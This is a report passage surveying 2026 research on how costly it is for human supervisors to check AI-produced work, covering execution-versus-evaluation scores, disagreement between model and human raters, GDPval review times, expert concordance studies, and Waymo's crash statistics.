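*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) measures how much of an occupation's work is execution rather than evaluation. Execution means producing a first version of something, such as a pay slip, a program, a report or a completed operation on a patient. Evaluation means judging whether an output is correct and fit for use, as an auditor does with other people's figures. A language model scored 19,265 O*NET task statements from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution, without seeing the job titles. An occupation's execution share is the average score of its tasks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones. The mean share is 0.68 across all occupations and 0.62 across white-collar ones.

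Whether work is execution or evaluation is separate from how routine it is. Complex surgery is execution but far from routine, while comparing a document with a fixed standard is very routine evaluation. Among white-collar occupations, Gan finds that mathematicians and floral designers mostly execute and do little routine work, while proofreaders, underwriters, accountants and sports officials do relatively routine evaluation.

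The scores don't measure how much time and effort it takes to check the work. Mathematicians and floral designers both produce things, but a formal proof is easy to check, while the only test of a bouquet is whether people like it. Evaluators' work also varies in how hard it is to check. A camera can show within seconds whether a line judge was right, but an insurer needs years of claims on many policies to find out whether an underwriter is any good.

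The execution share is useful for oversight in a different way, because it separates doing work from checking it. If a company gives a payroll clerk's work to AI, the people who checked the clerk can check the AI, but if it gives an auditor's work to AI, somebody has to decide whether to trust the AI's checks. Gan also uses this distinction to model how checking keeps pace with output and how evaluators acquire their skill.

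Gan tested the scores against human opinion unusually carefully. Four coders independently scored a random sample of 200 task statements without seeing the job titles or the model's scores. They disagreed a lot. Two coders' scores for the same statement differed by 23.8 points on average, and the typical correlation between two coders was only 0.522. One coder's average score was 55.5 and another's was 74.3, so they also disagreed about how much of the work was execution overall.

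The model's scores had a correlation of 0.806 with the average of the four coders' scores. Gan then left out each coder in turn and tested whether that coder's scores or the model's better predicted the scores of the other three. The model's scores were the better predictor all four times. In one case the margin was large, with a correlation of 0.808 for the model and 0.544 for the coder. The model's scores are therefore a better guide to what people think on average than one person's scores.

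People's average opinion might still be wrong, and Gan acknowledges that no outside standard exists to check it against. Such a standard is hard to imagine. For example, if a head chef tastes a sauce and adds salt, whether that is producing or judging depends mostly on how one uses the words.

O*NET already collected similar data through surveys that measure how much each occupation involves activities such as comparing information with standards, inspecting, monitoring and coaching. Gan combined these into a single measure and tested whether it or the execution share better explained which white-collar occupations grew between 2019 and 2025. In the fullest comparison, the O*NET measure explained a further 5.8% of the variation in growth, and the execution share a further 1.1%. Unlike the O*NET measure, the execution share is available for individual tasks, so researchers can compare it with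 a score for whether AI can do the same task.

Employment grew more slowly in execution-heavy white-collar occupations in every period from 2012 on, with no change in the pattern after 2022, so Gan doesn't attribute it to AI.

### What a check would cost

*The Distillation of Work* (2026) directly scores how hard work is to check. It is a white paper from Seampoint, a firm that advises companies on where to use AI. A panel of four language models assessed 18,898 tasks in 848 jobs. The framework has four constraints on handing a task to AI: how much damage an error would do, how hard the output is to verify, whether a person has to take responsibility, and whether the task involves physical work in unpredictable surroundings. The verification constraint concerns whether someone can check the output without redoing the work, which is close to what this report needs to measure.

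Seampoint scores each task by its most severe constraint, so one serious obstacle is enough to keep the task with people. On this basis, it estimates that companies today could safely delegate work worth 15.7% of US wages to AI. About a third of that is scheduling, email and other coordination.

Whatcott (2026), writing for the firm in *The Backstory Behind "The Distillation of Work"*, reports that the effort needed to check a task predicted its resistance to AI more strongly than anything else. Checking took trivial effort for 90% of the tasks the firm classed as ready to hand over. For 73% of the tasks with high resistance, checking took about as much effort as doing the work, or more.

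Most of the first figure follows from the method. If a task counts as ready only when none of the four constraints is severe, then ready tasks will be easy to check, whatever companies actually do. The second figure also follows partly from the method. Suppose each constraint were severe for a random 40% of tasks, independently of the others. A task would have no severe constraints with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the rule would block the other 87%. Verification would then be a severe constraint for 0.40/0.87, or 46%, of the blocked tasks by chance alone.

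The firm's 73% is well above 46%. But under a rule like this, the constraint that best "predicts" resistance is the one the models most often rated as severe. The firm also assigned the resistance category, rather than recording whether companies turned AI down. The finding therefore shows only that four language models rated a lot of work as expensive to verify. A lot of work may well be expensive to verify, but that claim needs other evidence.

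One of Whatcott's examples suggests that the ratings may also be too generous in places. Whatcott says that if AI writes a test for existing software, the developer can run it and see at once whether it passes. But a badly written test could pass even if the software were broken, and the developer would have to read the test, or break the software on purpose, to find out.

The four models agreed well, scoring 0.81 on a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But Seampoint does not report comparing their ratings with the time real checks take, and it shares the full method and database only with partners. The firm funded its own study and says its managers have no concentrated stake in any AI vendor, but it sells advice on the problem the paper describes.

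*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) rates each piece of work for the reasoning it needs, the physical difficulty of using AI, and the legal or professional rules in the way. The paper calls this scheme CDR, for cognitive, deployment and regulatory, and finds that 40.2% of US labour time goes to work that passes on all three. One of its tests is whether two workers would produce the same output. This is close to checkability, because a supervisor can then compare their results. But the scheme does not rate whether work can be checked, and the paper leaves the consequences of failure, and how verification affects them, to a later paper.

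*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) scores 2,087 work activities from 0 to 3 for how well AI could do them, and from 1 to 5 for the harm a failure would cause. These two scores determine an automation score between 0 and 1. If a failure could injure or kill someone, the automation score is zero however capable the AI is. If it could bring a serious lawsuit, the score can't exceed 0.3. To test the risk scores, 31 experts rated a sample of 100 activities. On the activities where the AI models had disagreed most, the managers and risk specialists gave an average risk rating of 2.86, compared with 2.51 from the models.

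An occupation's risk doesn't reliably indicate how easily its work can be checked. A pharmacist who miscounts tablets could kill somebody, but a colleague can recount them in a minute. An editor who cuts the wrong chapter from a novel will injure nobody, but there is no such simple way to find the mistake. Editors have the second-highest automation score in Gao and Huang's ranking, about 0.70, partly because their errors do little harm. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink find that editors' digital work is exposed to AI but hard to train AI on. A publisher who looked only at risk might conclude that editing needs little supervision, even though its quality is hard to judge.

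Workers surveyed for O*NET rate their occupation as a whole on how serious a mistake would be if nobody could readily correct it, and on how important it is to be exact. These ratings are useful for deciding how much checking a job deserves, but they don't measure whether a checker would notice a mistake.

There are three separate questions to ask about a task: whether developers can train a machine on it, whether the worker judges work or produces it, and whether a supervisor can check the result. The table gives some examples. The entries in the last two columns are rough judgements, except for Gan's finding that proofreaders mostly evaluate.

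| Occupation | RL Feasibility Index | Produces or judges? | Can a supervisor check the work cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | 75.2 | Mostly produces | Mostly |
| Proofreader | 75.5 | Mostly judges | Corrections yes, missed errors no |
| Dishwasher | 0 | Produces | Yes, at a glance |
| Mental health counsellor | Slightly above the median | Both | No |
| Chief executive | Below the median | Both | No |

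There appears to be no validated public index for the third question. The closest substitute is probably the verification dimension of the RL Feasibility Index, taken separately from the other seven, though its scores would be too generous. The model scores tasks using a rubric that allows for methods researchers could plausibly develop within five years, including AI judges. A task can therefore score well because a developer might one day automate the check, even if a supervisor has no easy way to check it now.

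Researchers could build a proper index of how much effort it takes to check work. In one respect it should be easier to validate than the execution share, because researchers can observe that effort. They could plant known faults in some outputs, give the outputs to supervisors, and record how long the supervisors take and how many faults they find. If a model's ratings predicted those results for a few hundred varied tasks, researchers would have some reason to trust its ratings of the remaining tasks.

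### Whether the raters agree

All these measures depend on the judgement of language models, and the choice of model can change the scores greatly. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models score the same O*NET tasks using Eloundou's rubric. According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's summary, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model, a 3.6-fold difference.

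The difference also affects research that uses the scores, because a study's result can depend on which model produced them. Yin and colleagues estimated the effect of AI exposure on US counties and found a negative, statistically significant effect with one model's scores and a positive but insignificant effect with another's.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found that models' ratings agree much more on which jobs are more exposed than on how exposed they are. They had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation, then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was in their own jobs. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another, but the correlations between the models' rankings of jobs ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

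Both results can be true because a small shift in scores can move many jobs across a threshold without changing their ranking. Suppose one model gives five jobs scores of 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.47 and 0.49, and another model scores each job 0.1 higher. The rankings are identical, but the first model puts no jobs above 0.5, while the second puts all five above it. Henseke and colleagues therefore use only the rankings in their later analysis.

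Even the rankings sometimes differ enough between models to change a study's findings. After 2022, the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations in Britain narrowed whichever model rated the occupations, although the narrowing had begun before ChatGPT. But the results for job adverts depended on the model. Once Henseke and colleagues allowed for which jobs people can do from home, adverts appeared to have held up better in exposed occupations using seven models' scores, and slightly worse using two.

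How useful a ranking is for oversight depends on the decision. A regulator choosing which five occupations to investigate first needs only the order, but a hospital deciding how many reviewers to hire needs to know how long the checks take, which a ranking doesn't show.

More encouraging results also mostly concern rankings. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, found correlations above 0.8 between reasoning models and concluded that AI annotation is robust. Correlations were higher for the RL Feasibility Index, at 0.965 to 0.971 between the occupation scores from Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, which all scored the same tasks.

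Those last figures probably overstate how well the three models agree, because they include the physical tasks. The models nearly always agreed about which tasks need a body, and all those tasks score zero. The same zeros raised the correlation with Eloundou's exposure score, which was 0.912 with them and 0.379 without them. Agreement between the models on office work alone may not fall nearly as far, but it is probably lower than 0.97.

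High agreement still wouldn't show that the scores are right. Henseke and colleagues break a model's rating down roughly as follows:

rating = G + b + d + u

G is the true value, b is an error that every model makes, d is an error particular to one model or its relatives, and u is noise. Averaging over many models shrinks d and u but not b. In the British study, averaging nine models raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96, but the size of b does not affect this figure.

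Language models may well make the same errors when they rate checkability. They learn much of what they know about jobs from similar text, and people who write about their profession may describe an orderly procedure with sign-offs at each stage. If the real reviews are hurried and partial, nine models could all rate the work as easier to check than it is. Running one model repeatedly protects even less against such errors. Henseke and colleagues found that repeated runs barely changed the ranking, while switching to a different version from the same company could change it as much as switching companies.

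Yin, Vu and Persico's more basic objection, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, is that the approach is circular, because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. They recommend that researchers at least report results from several models. The circularity is most obvious for exposure, where a model rates its own abilities. It is less direct for checkability, which depends on what a supervisor can do, but a model that can't detect the faults in a kind of work may also fail to recognize that the work is hard to check.

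It isn't clear that human raters would do better, since Gan's four coders were so far apart. Records of actual use aren't fully reliable either. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows that scores built from chatbot conversations partly reflect who the customers are. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but 3.4% of US employment. Changing only the source of the conversations changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. A conversation log can also show that someone asked for a contract, but usually not whether anyone read it carefully afterwards.

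### What an average hides

An occupation's average can hide large differences between its tasks, as the accountant's did. In the RL Feasibility Index, the standard deviation, which measures how spread out scores are, is 28.9 for tasks but only 18.5 for occupations. Microbiologists' laboratory work, for example, scores zero because it is physical, while their documentation and analysis can score well, so their average describes neither part of the job. For checkability, it would help to publish both the average and the share of an occupation's tasks that score below some minimum.

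Single tasks can have the same problem. O*NET's "diagnose and repair heating systems" combines two activities. A customer can check the repair by touching the radiator, but may not know whether the diagnosis was right or the engineer replaced a working pump. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga therefore divide O*NET's 18,796 tasks into 23,850 activities to rate.

Gao and Huang also split tasks into activities, and then give each task the lowest automation score among its activities. If four activities score 1 and the fifth scores 0, the average is 0.8 but the task gets 0, since a person still has to do the fifth. Whether the lowest score would also be right for checkability depends on how the parts of a task fit together. One bad assumption about future sales can ruin a whole merger memo, so the hardest part to check should probably decide the score. In a payroll run of 500 pay slips, the other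 499 can still be checked if one can't, so an average is fairer.

People with the same job title do different work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report that feasibility is highest at mid-level seniority and lowest among executives, but they give every position the score of its occupation. A trainee who reconciles ledgers and a senior accountant who values private companies therefore count as equally easy to automate. Henseke and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking workers which tasks matter in their own jobs, so two accountants can get different scores. Their latest survey wave covers 5,784 British workers.

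## Which kinds of work can be checked cheaply

Researchers have not timed checks across the whole range of occupations, so any account of which work is quick to check rests mostly on judgement. The table gives rough guesses at how much time people normally spend on a check, as a share of the time the work took. The last column gives the basis for each guess.

| Kind of work | Typical output | Usual check | Rough cost of the check | When a mistake usually shows | Basis |
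|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical and bookkeeping | A month's ledger | Reconciliation with the bank | 1–5% | Days to weeks | Judgement |
| Software | A change to a program | Automated tests and a colleague's review | 5–25% | Seconds if a test fails, years for some security flaws | Judgement |
| Engineering design | Drawings and calculations for a bridge | A second engineer's calculations | 10–30% | Before building starts, or decades later | Judgement |
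| Law | A contract or court brief | A senior lawyer's review | 10–30% | Weeks for a brief; years or never for a contract | Judgement, plus a measurement of reviewers' agreement |
| Medicine | A diagnosis | Laboratory tests, follow-up, sometimes a second reader | Almost nothing to 100% | Hours to years | Judgement, plus a measurement of doctors' agreement |
| Audit and finance | Audited accounts | A second partner's review | 5–15% | Years, often when the company gets into trouble | Judgement |
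| Scientific research | A paper | Peer review | 1–3% | Years, or never | Judgement, plus a measurement of referees' agreement |
| Management and policy | A reorganisation plan | Discussion by a board or committee | 1–10% | Years, or never | Judgement |
| Teaching and therapy | A term of lessons or a course of treatment | Exams, questionnaires, occasional observation | 2–10% | Months to decades | Judgement |
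| Driving | A journey | None, unless there is a crash | Almost nothing | At once in a crash, otherwise never | Measurement for crash totals, judgement for the rest |
| Manual trades | A rewired kitchen | An inspector's visit and an electrical test | 1–5% | At once on the surface, years later behind a wall | Judgement |

A low figure in the cost column can mean that the work is easy to check or that people don't check it very thoroughly. Reconciling a ledger takes little time and largely establishes whether it is correct. In peer review, other scientists read a paper before a journal accepts it. These referees spend a few hours on work that may have taken a year, and they don't repeat the experiment, which could cost as much as the original.

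### Cheap and costly tasks in the same line of work

The table gives one output for each kind of work, but the same people produce other outputs that are much easier or harder to check. An office clerk who keeps the ledger may also tidy the customer database by deciding which records belong to the same person. Two records for John Smith at one address may be duplicates or may belong to a father and son, and a supervisor would have to phone the household to find out.

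In software, a failing test shows within seconds that something is wrong. But a security flaw may do no visible harm for years, because the program works normally for everyone who isn't attacking it. A passing test is weaker evidence than a failing one, since it covers only what somebody thought to test. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that a program change can pass a benchmark's tests and still not do what developers expect.

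An engineer can check the load on a beam with standard formulas in minutes, but checking that the formulas cover everything that matters is much harder. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, it swayed sideways under the crowd. Pedestrians unconsciously adjusted their steps to the movement, which made it worse. The design codes of the time didn't cover this effect, so a second engineer who followed them would probably have approved the design too.

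Law has one of the sharpest contrasts between work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. A trainee with a legal database can confirm in a few minutes that a case cited in a brief exists, and in perhaps half an hour that it supports the lawyer's point. Legal strategy is much harder to check. A client who settles for $2 million never learns what a jury would have awarded, and one who loses at trial may still have had good advice.

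A nurse can recalculate a drug dose from the patient's weight in under a minute. It is much harder to check a decision to give a healthy 60-year-old a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. If the patient has no heart attack in the next ten years, the statin may have prevented one, or the patient may not have had one anyway. In finance, an auditor can confirm a company's cash by writing to its bank. It is harder to check whether a lender has set aside enough for bad loans, because that depends on how many borrowers lose their jobs in the next recession.

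A referee who has a paper's data can rerun the statistics in an afternoon, but nobody outside the laboratory can easily tell whether the team tried six analyses and reported only the one that worked. A ministry can count the grants it paid to small firms but not the jobs those grants created, since some firms would have hired people anyway. A machine can mark a multiple-choice test, but a class's good marks may be due to its current teacher, last year's teacher or the parents. Judging a therapist's work is difficult for an additional reason, because many people seek help when they feel at their worst and would have improved somewhat without it.

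Much manual work is easy to inspect. Anyone can see whether tiles are straight, and a plumber's customer can turn on the tap. But builders cover some of their work with later work, and then the timing of a check can matter more than the inspector's skill. The waterproof layer in a shower goes under the tiles, so a gap in it may go unnoticed for years, until the ceiling below starts to sag. An inspector could find the gap in minutes before the tiles go on, but afterwards somebody has to break the tiles to find it.

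### GDPval and the time a review takes

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models do the paid work of 44 occupations. It also timed professionals as they judged the results, which provides the most useful measurement of how long a review takes. The team works for OpenAI, which makes some of the models tested.

The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The aim was to pick the five mainly digital occupations in each sector whose workers earn the most in total. A model classified each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, after weighting, were digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

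Professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work. They needed at least four years' experience and averaged 14. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. At least three reviewers, and five on average, checked each of the 1,320 tasks. The published comparisons use 220 of them, five from each occupation.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which reuses the same tasks, gives one as an example. A technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page plan of the stage that shows every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker. It takes a few seconds to check that the drummer's loudspeaker is in the requested position. Only an experienced person can judge whether a crew at an unfamiliar venue could set up quickly from the plan, and perhaps not with certainty.

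Patwardhan and colleagues gave other experts from the same occupation the request and the reference files, and asked them to rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model tried each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a machine. For example, OpenAI's models often used long dashes, and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work.

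A professional took 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, and a grader took 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt, about 27% as long. The professionals estimated their own times, and other reviewers checked those estimates. Software recorded the graders' times.

This ratio could be too high or too low for ordinary supervision. The graders had to read at least two pieces of work, so a supervisor with only one to read might be quicker. But the graders only had to decide which piece was better. A supervisor who has to find every serious mistake, and take the blame for any that get through, would probably need longer.

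Reviews also take up much of the time that a model saves. Suppose an expert lets a model try a task, reviews the attempt, and does the job from scratch if the attempt isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the chance that the attempt is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need alone. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, so M was under five minutes. It beat the professional's work in 39% of comparisons. With these numbers T is about 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have been quicker working alone.

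This calculation slightly understates how much the models help, because it assumes that the expert redoes everything that isn't better than a professional's work. If w rises to 85%, the expert becomes about 2.3 times as fast. But even a perfect, instant model couldn't make the expert more than 3.7 times as fast (404/109) if every attempt needs a full review.

### What the GDPval graders disagreed about

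The experts who spent those 109 minutes often came to different conclusions. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is then

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so they agree fully if they make the same choice and by half if only one of them calls a tie. The average was 71%.

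That rate of agreement is lower than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, and two who chose at random but favoured the professional 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. So experts can recognise poor work fairly reliably, but they often disagree about which of two good pieces of work is better.

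A follow-up had similar results. Patwardhan and colleagues took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was. In about 23% of the ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work to be the better of the two. The most common rating was that the work was usable but not as good. In roughly 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, a category that would include a wrong diagnosis.

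The team also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5, which was faster and cheaper than the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. It agreed with them less on work from OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output, and it couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts.

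Models have improved quickly on this test. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 later reached 70.9% and GPT-5.4 83.0%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

More recent results mostly compare models with one another. For its July models, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives only scores from Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra launched in September without a GDPval score. In Artificial Analysis's version, a panel of judges compares pairs of models, and the results are converted to Elo ratings, as used in chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse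 Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are practically tied. The ratings don't measure how much better than a professional any of them is.

GDPval probably makes office work look easier to check than it is. It leaves out tasks that depend on confidential information, unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people, and every grader has the full request and all the files. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, so that the model had to work out the context, GPT-5 did worse. Hua and colleagues note that when any benchmark supplies the right sources, the score is weaker evidence that the model could have found them. A grader who has all the sources also skips one of the slower parts of a real review, finding out what the author should have read.

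### How often experts agree in medicine, law and science

A second opinion is a common check on professional work, so it matters how often the second expert agrees with the first. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Joann Elmore and colleagues gave 115 American pathologists 60 slides each of breast tissue, from a set of 240 cases, and compared their diagnoses with those a panel of three specialists had agreed on. The pathologists matched the panel 75% of the time.

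The average combines very different results for easy and hard cases. For invasive cancer, the pathologists matched the panel 96% of the time. For atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous, they matched it only 48% of the time. A second opinion would be most useful to a patient with atypia, but a second pathologist might well disagree with the first, and the disagreement would not show which of them was right.

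Lawyers and their assistants disagree about simpler questions, such as whether a document is relevant. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Herbert Roitblat and colleagues had two teams review the same 5,000 documents from a government inquiry into a merger. The teams agreed on about 70% of them, but most of the documents were irrelevant, and many of those were easy to agree on. Of the documents that at least one team considered relevant, both teams chose only 28%. A company that relied on one team could miss many documents that the other would have handed over.

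The raw disagreement rate is also misleading in the best-known test of peer review. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which made different decisions about 26% of them. Because each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the papers, choosing at random would have produced different decisions about only 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected more than half.

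In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, compared the referees' scores with how often other researchers later cited the papers. They found no correlation among accepted papers and some correlation among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the result suggests that the referees were better at spotting weak papers than at choosing between strong ones.

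The pathologists, the referees and the GDPval graders all seem to find extreme cases easier to judge than middling ones. One expert reader may be enough for a supervisor who mainly wants to stop terrible work, but even several may not be able to tell good work from slightly better work, and paying for them could waste money. As AI models improve, a larger share of their work will fall in the range where experts disagree.

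### Single cases and totals

Sometimes nobody can judge a single decision, but thousands are easy to judge together. Driving is a good example because crashes are rare, hard to miss and usually recorded. In September 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo said that over 271 million miles its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026).

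These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes (3.8 per million miles) and that Waymo's cars had about 185 (0.7 per million miles). Chance would rarely move a count of 185 by more than about 30, so it can't explain the difference.

A passenger who arrives safely after one five-mile trip learns practically nothing about how good the driver was. The chance of an injury crash on that trip is about 1 in 53,000 at the human rate and about 1 in 290,000 at Waymo's rate, so a safe arrival is almost equally likely either way. Even 100,000 miles wouldn't help much, because a driver at the human rate would have a 69% chance of completing them without an injury crash, compared with 93% for Waymo.

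Most people never drive far enough for anyone to measure their safety this way. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles and, at the human rate, would have about two injury crashes. With so few crashes, a very good driver could by chance have more than a bad one. Waymo's cars, however, run much the same software, so their combined miles are roughly one driver's record. AI may therefore make some kinds of work easier to check than when millions of different people did them.

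The count of Waymo's crashes is fairly solid, but the comparison with people is easier to dispute because it depends on which human drivers, roads and crashes the company uses. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but advises some caution about the method. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

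Independent evidence supports the same conclusion, though. A study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because they cover different distances and Waymo counted only crashes that caused injuries. Still, either one would have to be very wrong to favor human drivers.

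Rarer harms need longer records. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), but this figure must be based on far fewer crashes than the 82% figure. Deaths are even rarer. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles at that rate would include about three deaths, too few to establish how much safer the cars are at avoiding them. A record can also go out of date, since a software update may change how every car in the fleet drives.

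In surgery, for example, evidence about one person's work builds up slowly. Suppose 2% of one surgeon's patients die and 4% of another's do (the numbers are invented), although the patients are equally ill. After 100 operations, the better surgeon would be expected to have lost two patients, but the worse one still has almost a one in four chance of having lost two or fewer. After 1,000 operations, the expected deaths are 20 and 40, and confusing the two surgeons is unlikely. Many surgeons would take years to do that many operations of one type.

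Work can be checked by its total results only if somebody records the outcomes, including the bad ones, and the cases are similar enough to add up. A clinic could give half its patients one therapy and half another, and learn which works better on average without knowing whether either therapy helped any particular patient. But a government that redesigns its pension system has only one case. It might be able to try the change in a few regions first, although voters there may object.

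A high overall success rate is also of limited use to someone who needs to know about one case. If an AI system diagnoses 98% of patients correctly, a hospital may reasonably decide to use it, but a patient still can't tell from that figure whether to believe their own diagnosis. Anyone in that position has to get their own case checked or accept the risk.

### Pay, seniority and prestige

Pay does not reliably predict how easily work can be checked. Lawyers earn more than payroll clerks and their work is usually harder to check, but there are many exceptions to this pattern. Professional footballers are among the best-paid workers in the world, and thousands of people watch everything they do on the pitch. Mathematicians' proofs are far easier to verify than most everyday writing, such as emails. A trader's profits appear every day, though they depend a lot on luck.

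Badly paid work can be very hard to check. A care worker who looks after someone with dementia often works alone, and the client may not remember what happened that morning. A hospital cleaner can leave a bed rail that looks spotless but still carries dangerous bacteria. If a night guard sees no burglars, the guard may have deterred them, or none may have come.

The connection with seniority is probably stronger. A manager can safely give junior staff work that is easy to check, because someone will notice mistakes before they do much harm. The manager tends to keep the rest. Senior people also make fewer and larger decisions, so their results accumulate slowly. A call-centre worker may handle 10,000 calls in a year, while a chief executive may make two or three acquisitions in a career.

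The RL Feasibility Index provides some indirect evidence for this. In an earlier version, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found average scores of 33.6 for entry-level positions, 36.7 for mid-level ones and 26.8 for executives. Physical work, which scores zero, probably lowers the entry-level figure, and the index doesn't score senior lawyers and trainees separately.

A prestigious title is poor evidence of whether someone's work is easy to check. Some occupations may be prestigious partly because their work is hard to check, so clients rely on titles and reputations. But chess grandmasters are prestigious too, and their results are public and exact.

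The type of activity is probably a better guide to how easily work can be checked than pay or rank. Hua and colleagues sorted 12,464 O*NET task statements from knowledge work into 18 activities that appear in many occupations. Record-keeping accounts for 882 statements and following set procedures for 735, and most of this work should be fairly easy to check. Advising, which is usually hard to check, accounts for only 403. Analysis is the largest group, with 1,732, and may be easy or hard to check. A report of last month's sales by region is easy to check against the till receipts, but an explanation of why sales fell may be wrong for years without anyone noticing. These counts don't show how much working time each activity takes.

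## Where AI output will outgrow human checking

According to Wei's verifier's law, developers can train AI best on work that is easy to check. If so, AI should take over that work first, and supervisors should be able to judge most of its output easily. AI would then run payroll long before it gave merger advice, and people would have some years to work out how to judge that advice.

Some evidence fits this argument. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that the first popular AI systems produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, collected about 888,000 files of instructions for AI agents from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and measured how closely the files resembled each occupation's O*NET tasks. This resemblance had a correlation of 0.56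 with the RL Feasibility Index but only 0.26 with how much people in each occupation's line of work use Claude. So people seem to build agents mainly for work that developers can train AI to do.

The need for checks may also slow the adoption of AI where checking is hard. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study from Anthropic, lists human verification among the reasons people don't yet use AI for everything it could do. For example, a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, but the study found no one using Claude for this.

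The argument fails if AI gets good at work that nobody can easily check, or if it produces so much checkable work that nobody has time to check it, and both seem likely.

### How AI gets good at work that people can't check

Skills can carry over from one kind of work to another. A model that learns to reason by solving maths and programming problems may also get better at planning a reorganisation, even if nobody scored its plans.

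The broadest evidence on this is in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 41 language models written assignments based on 6,648 O*NET tasks, and people with experience of the work rated the answers more than 60,000 times. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. The success rate was 55.6% for computing and mathematical jobs, 56.0% for management, and 61.5% for community and social services. If AI were good only at checkable work, computing should be far ahead of the other two.

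Assignment length doesn't explain this, because a tenfold increase lowered success by only about 6.6 percentage points. Small differences between fields shouldn't carry much weight, though. In the March version of the study, which had about 17,000 ratings, Mertens and colleagues put computing three points ahead of management.

The study doesn't show where the models' skills came from, and they may have learned about management from books rather than from practising on code. It probably also understates how good AI is at programming, because the models had to answer in at most 700 words and couldn't open files or run tests. A rater's approval is weaker evidence in social work than in programming, since a plausible care plan can still be wrong, but a supervisor reviewing the plan would have the same difficulty.

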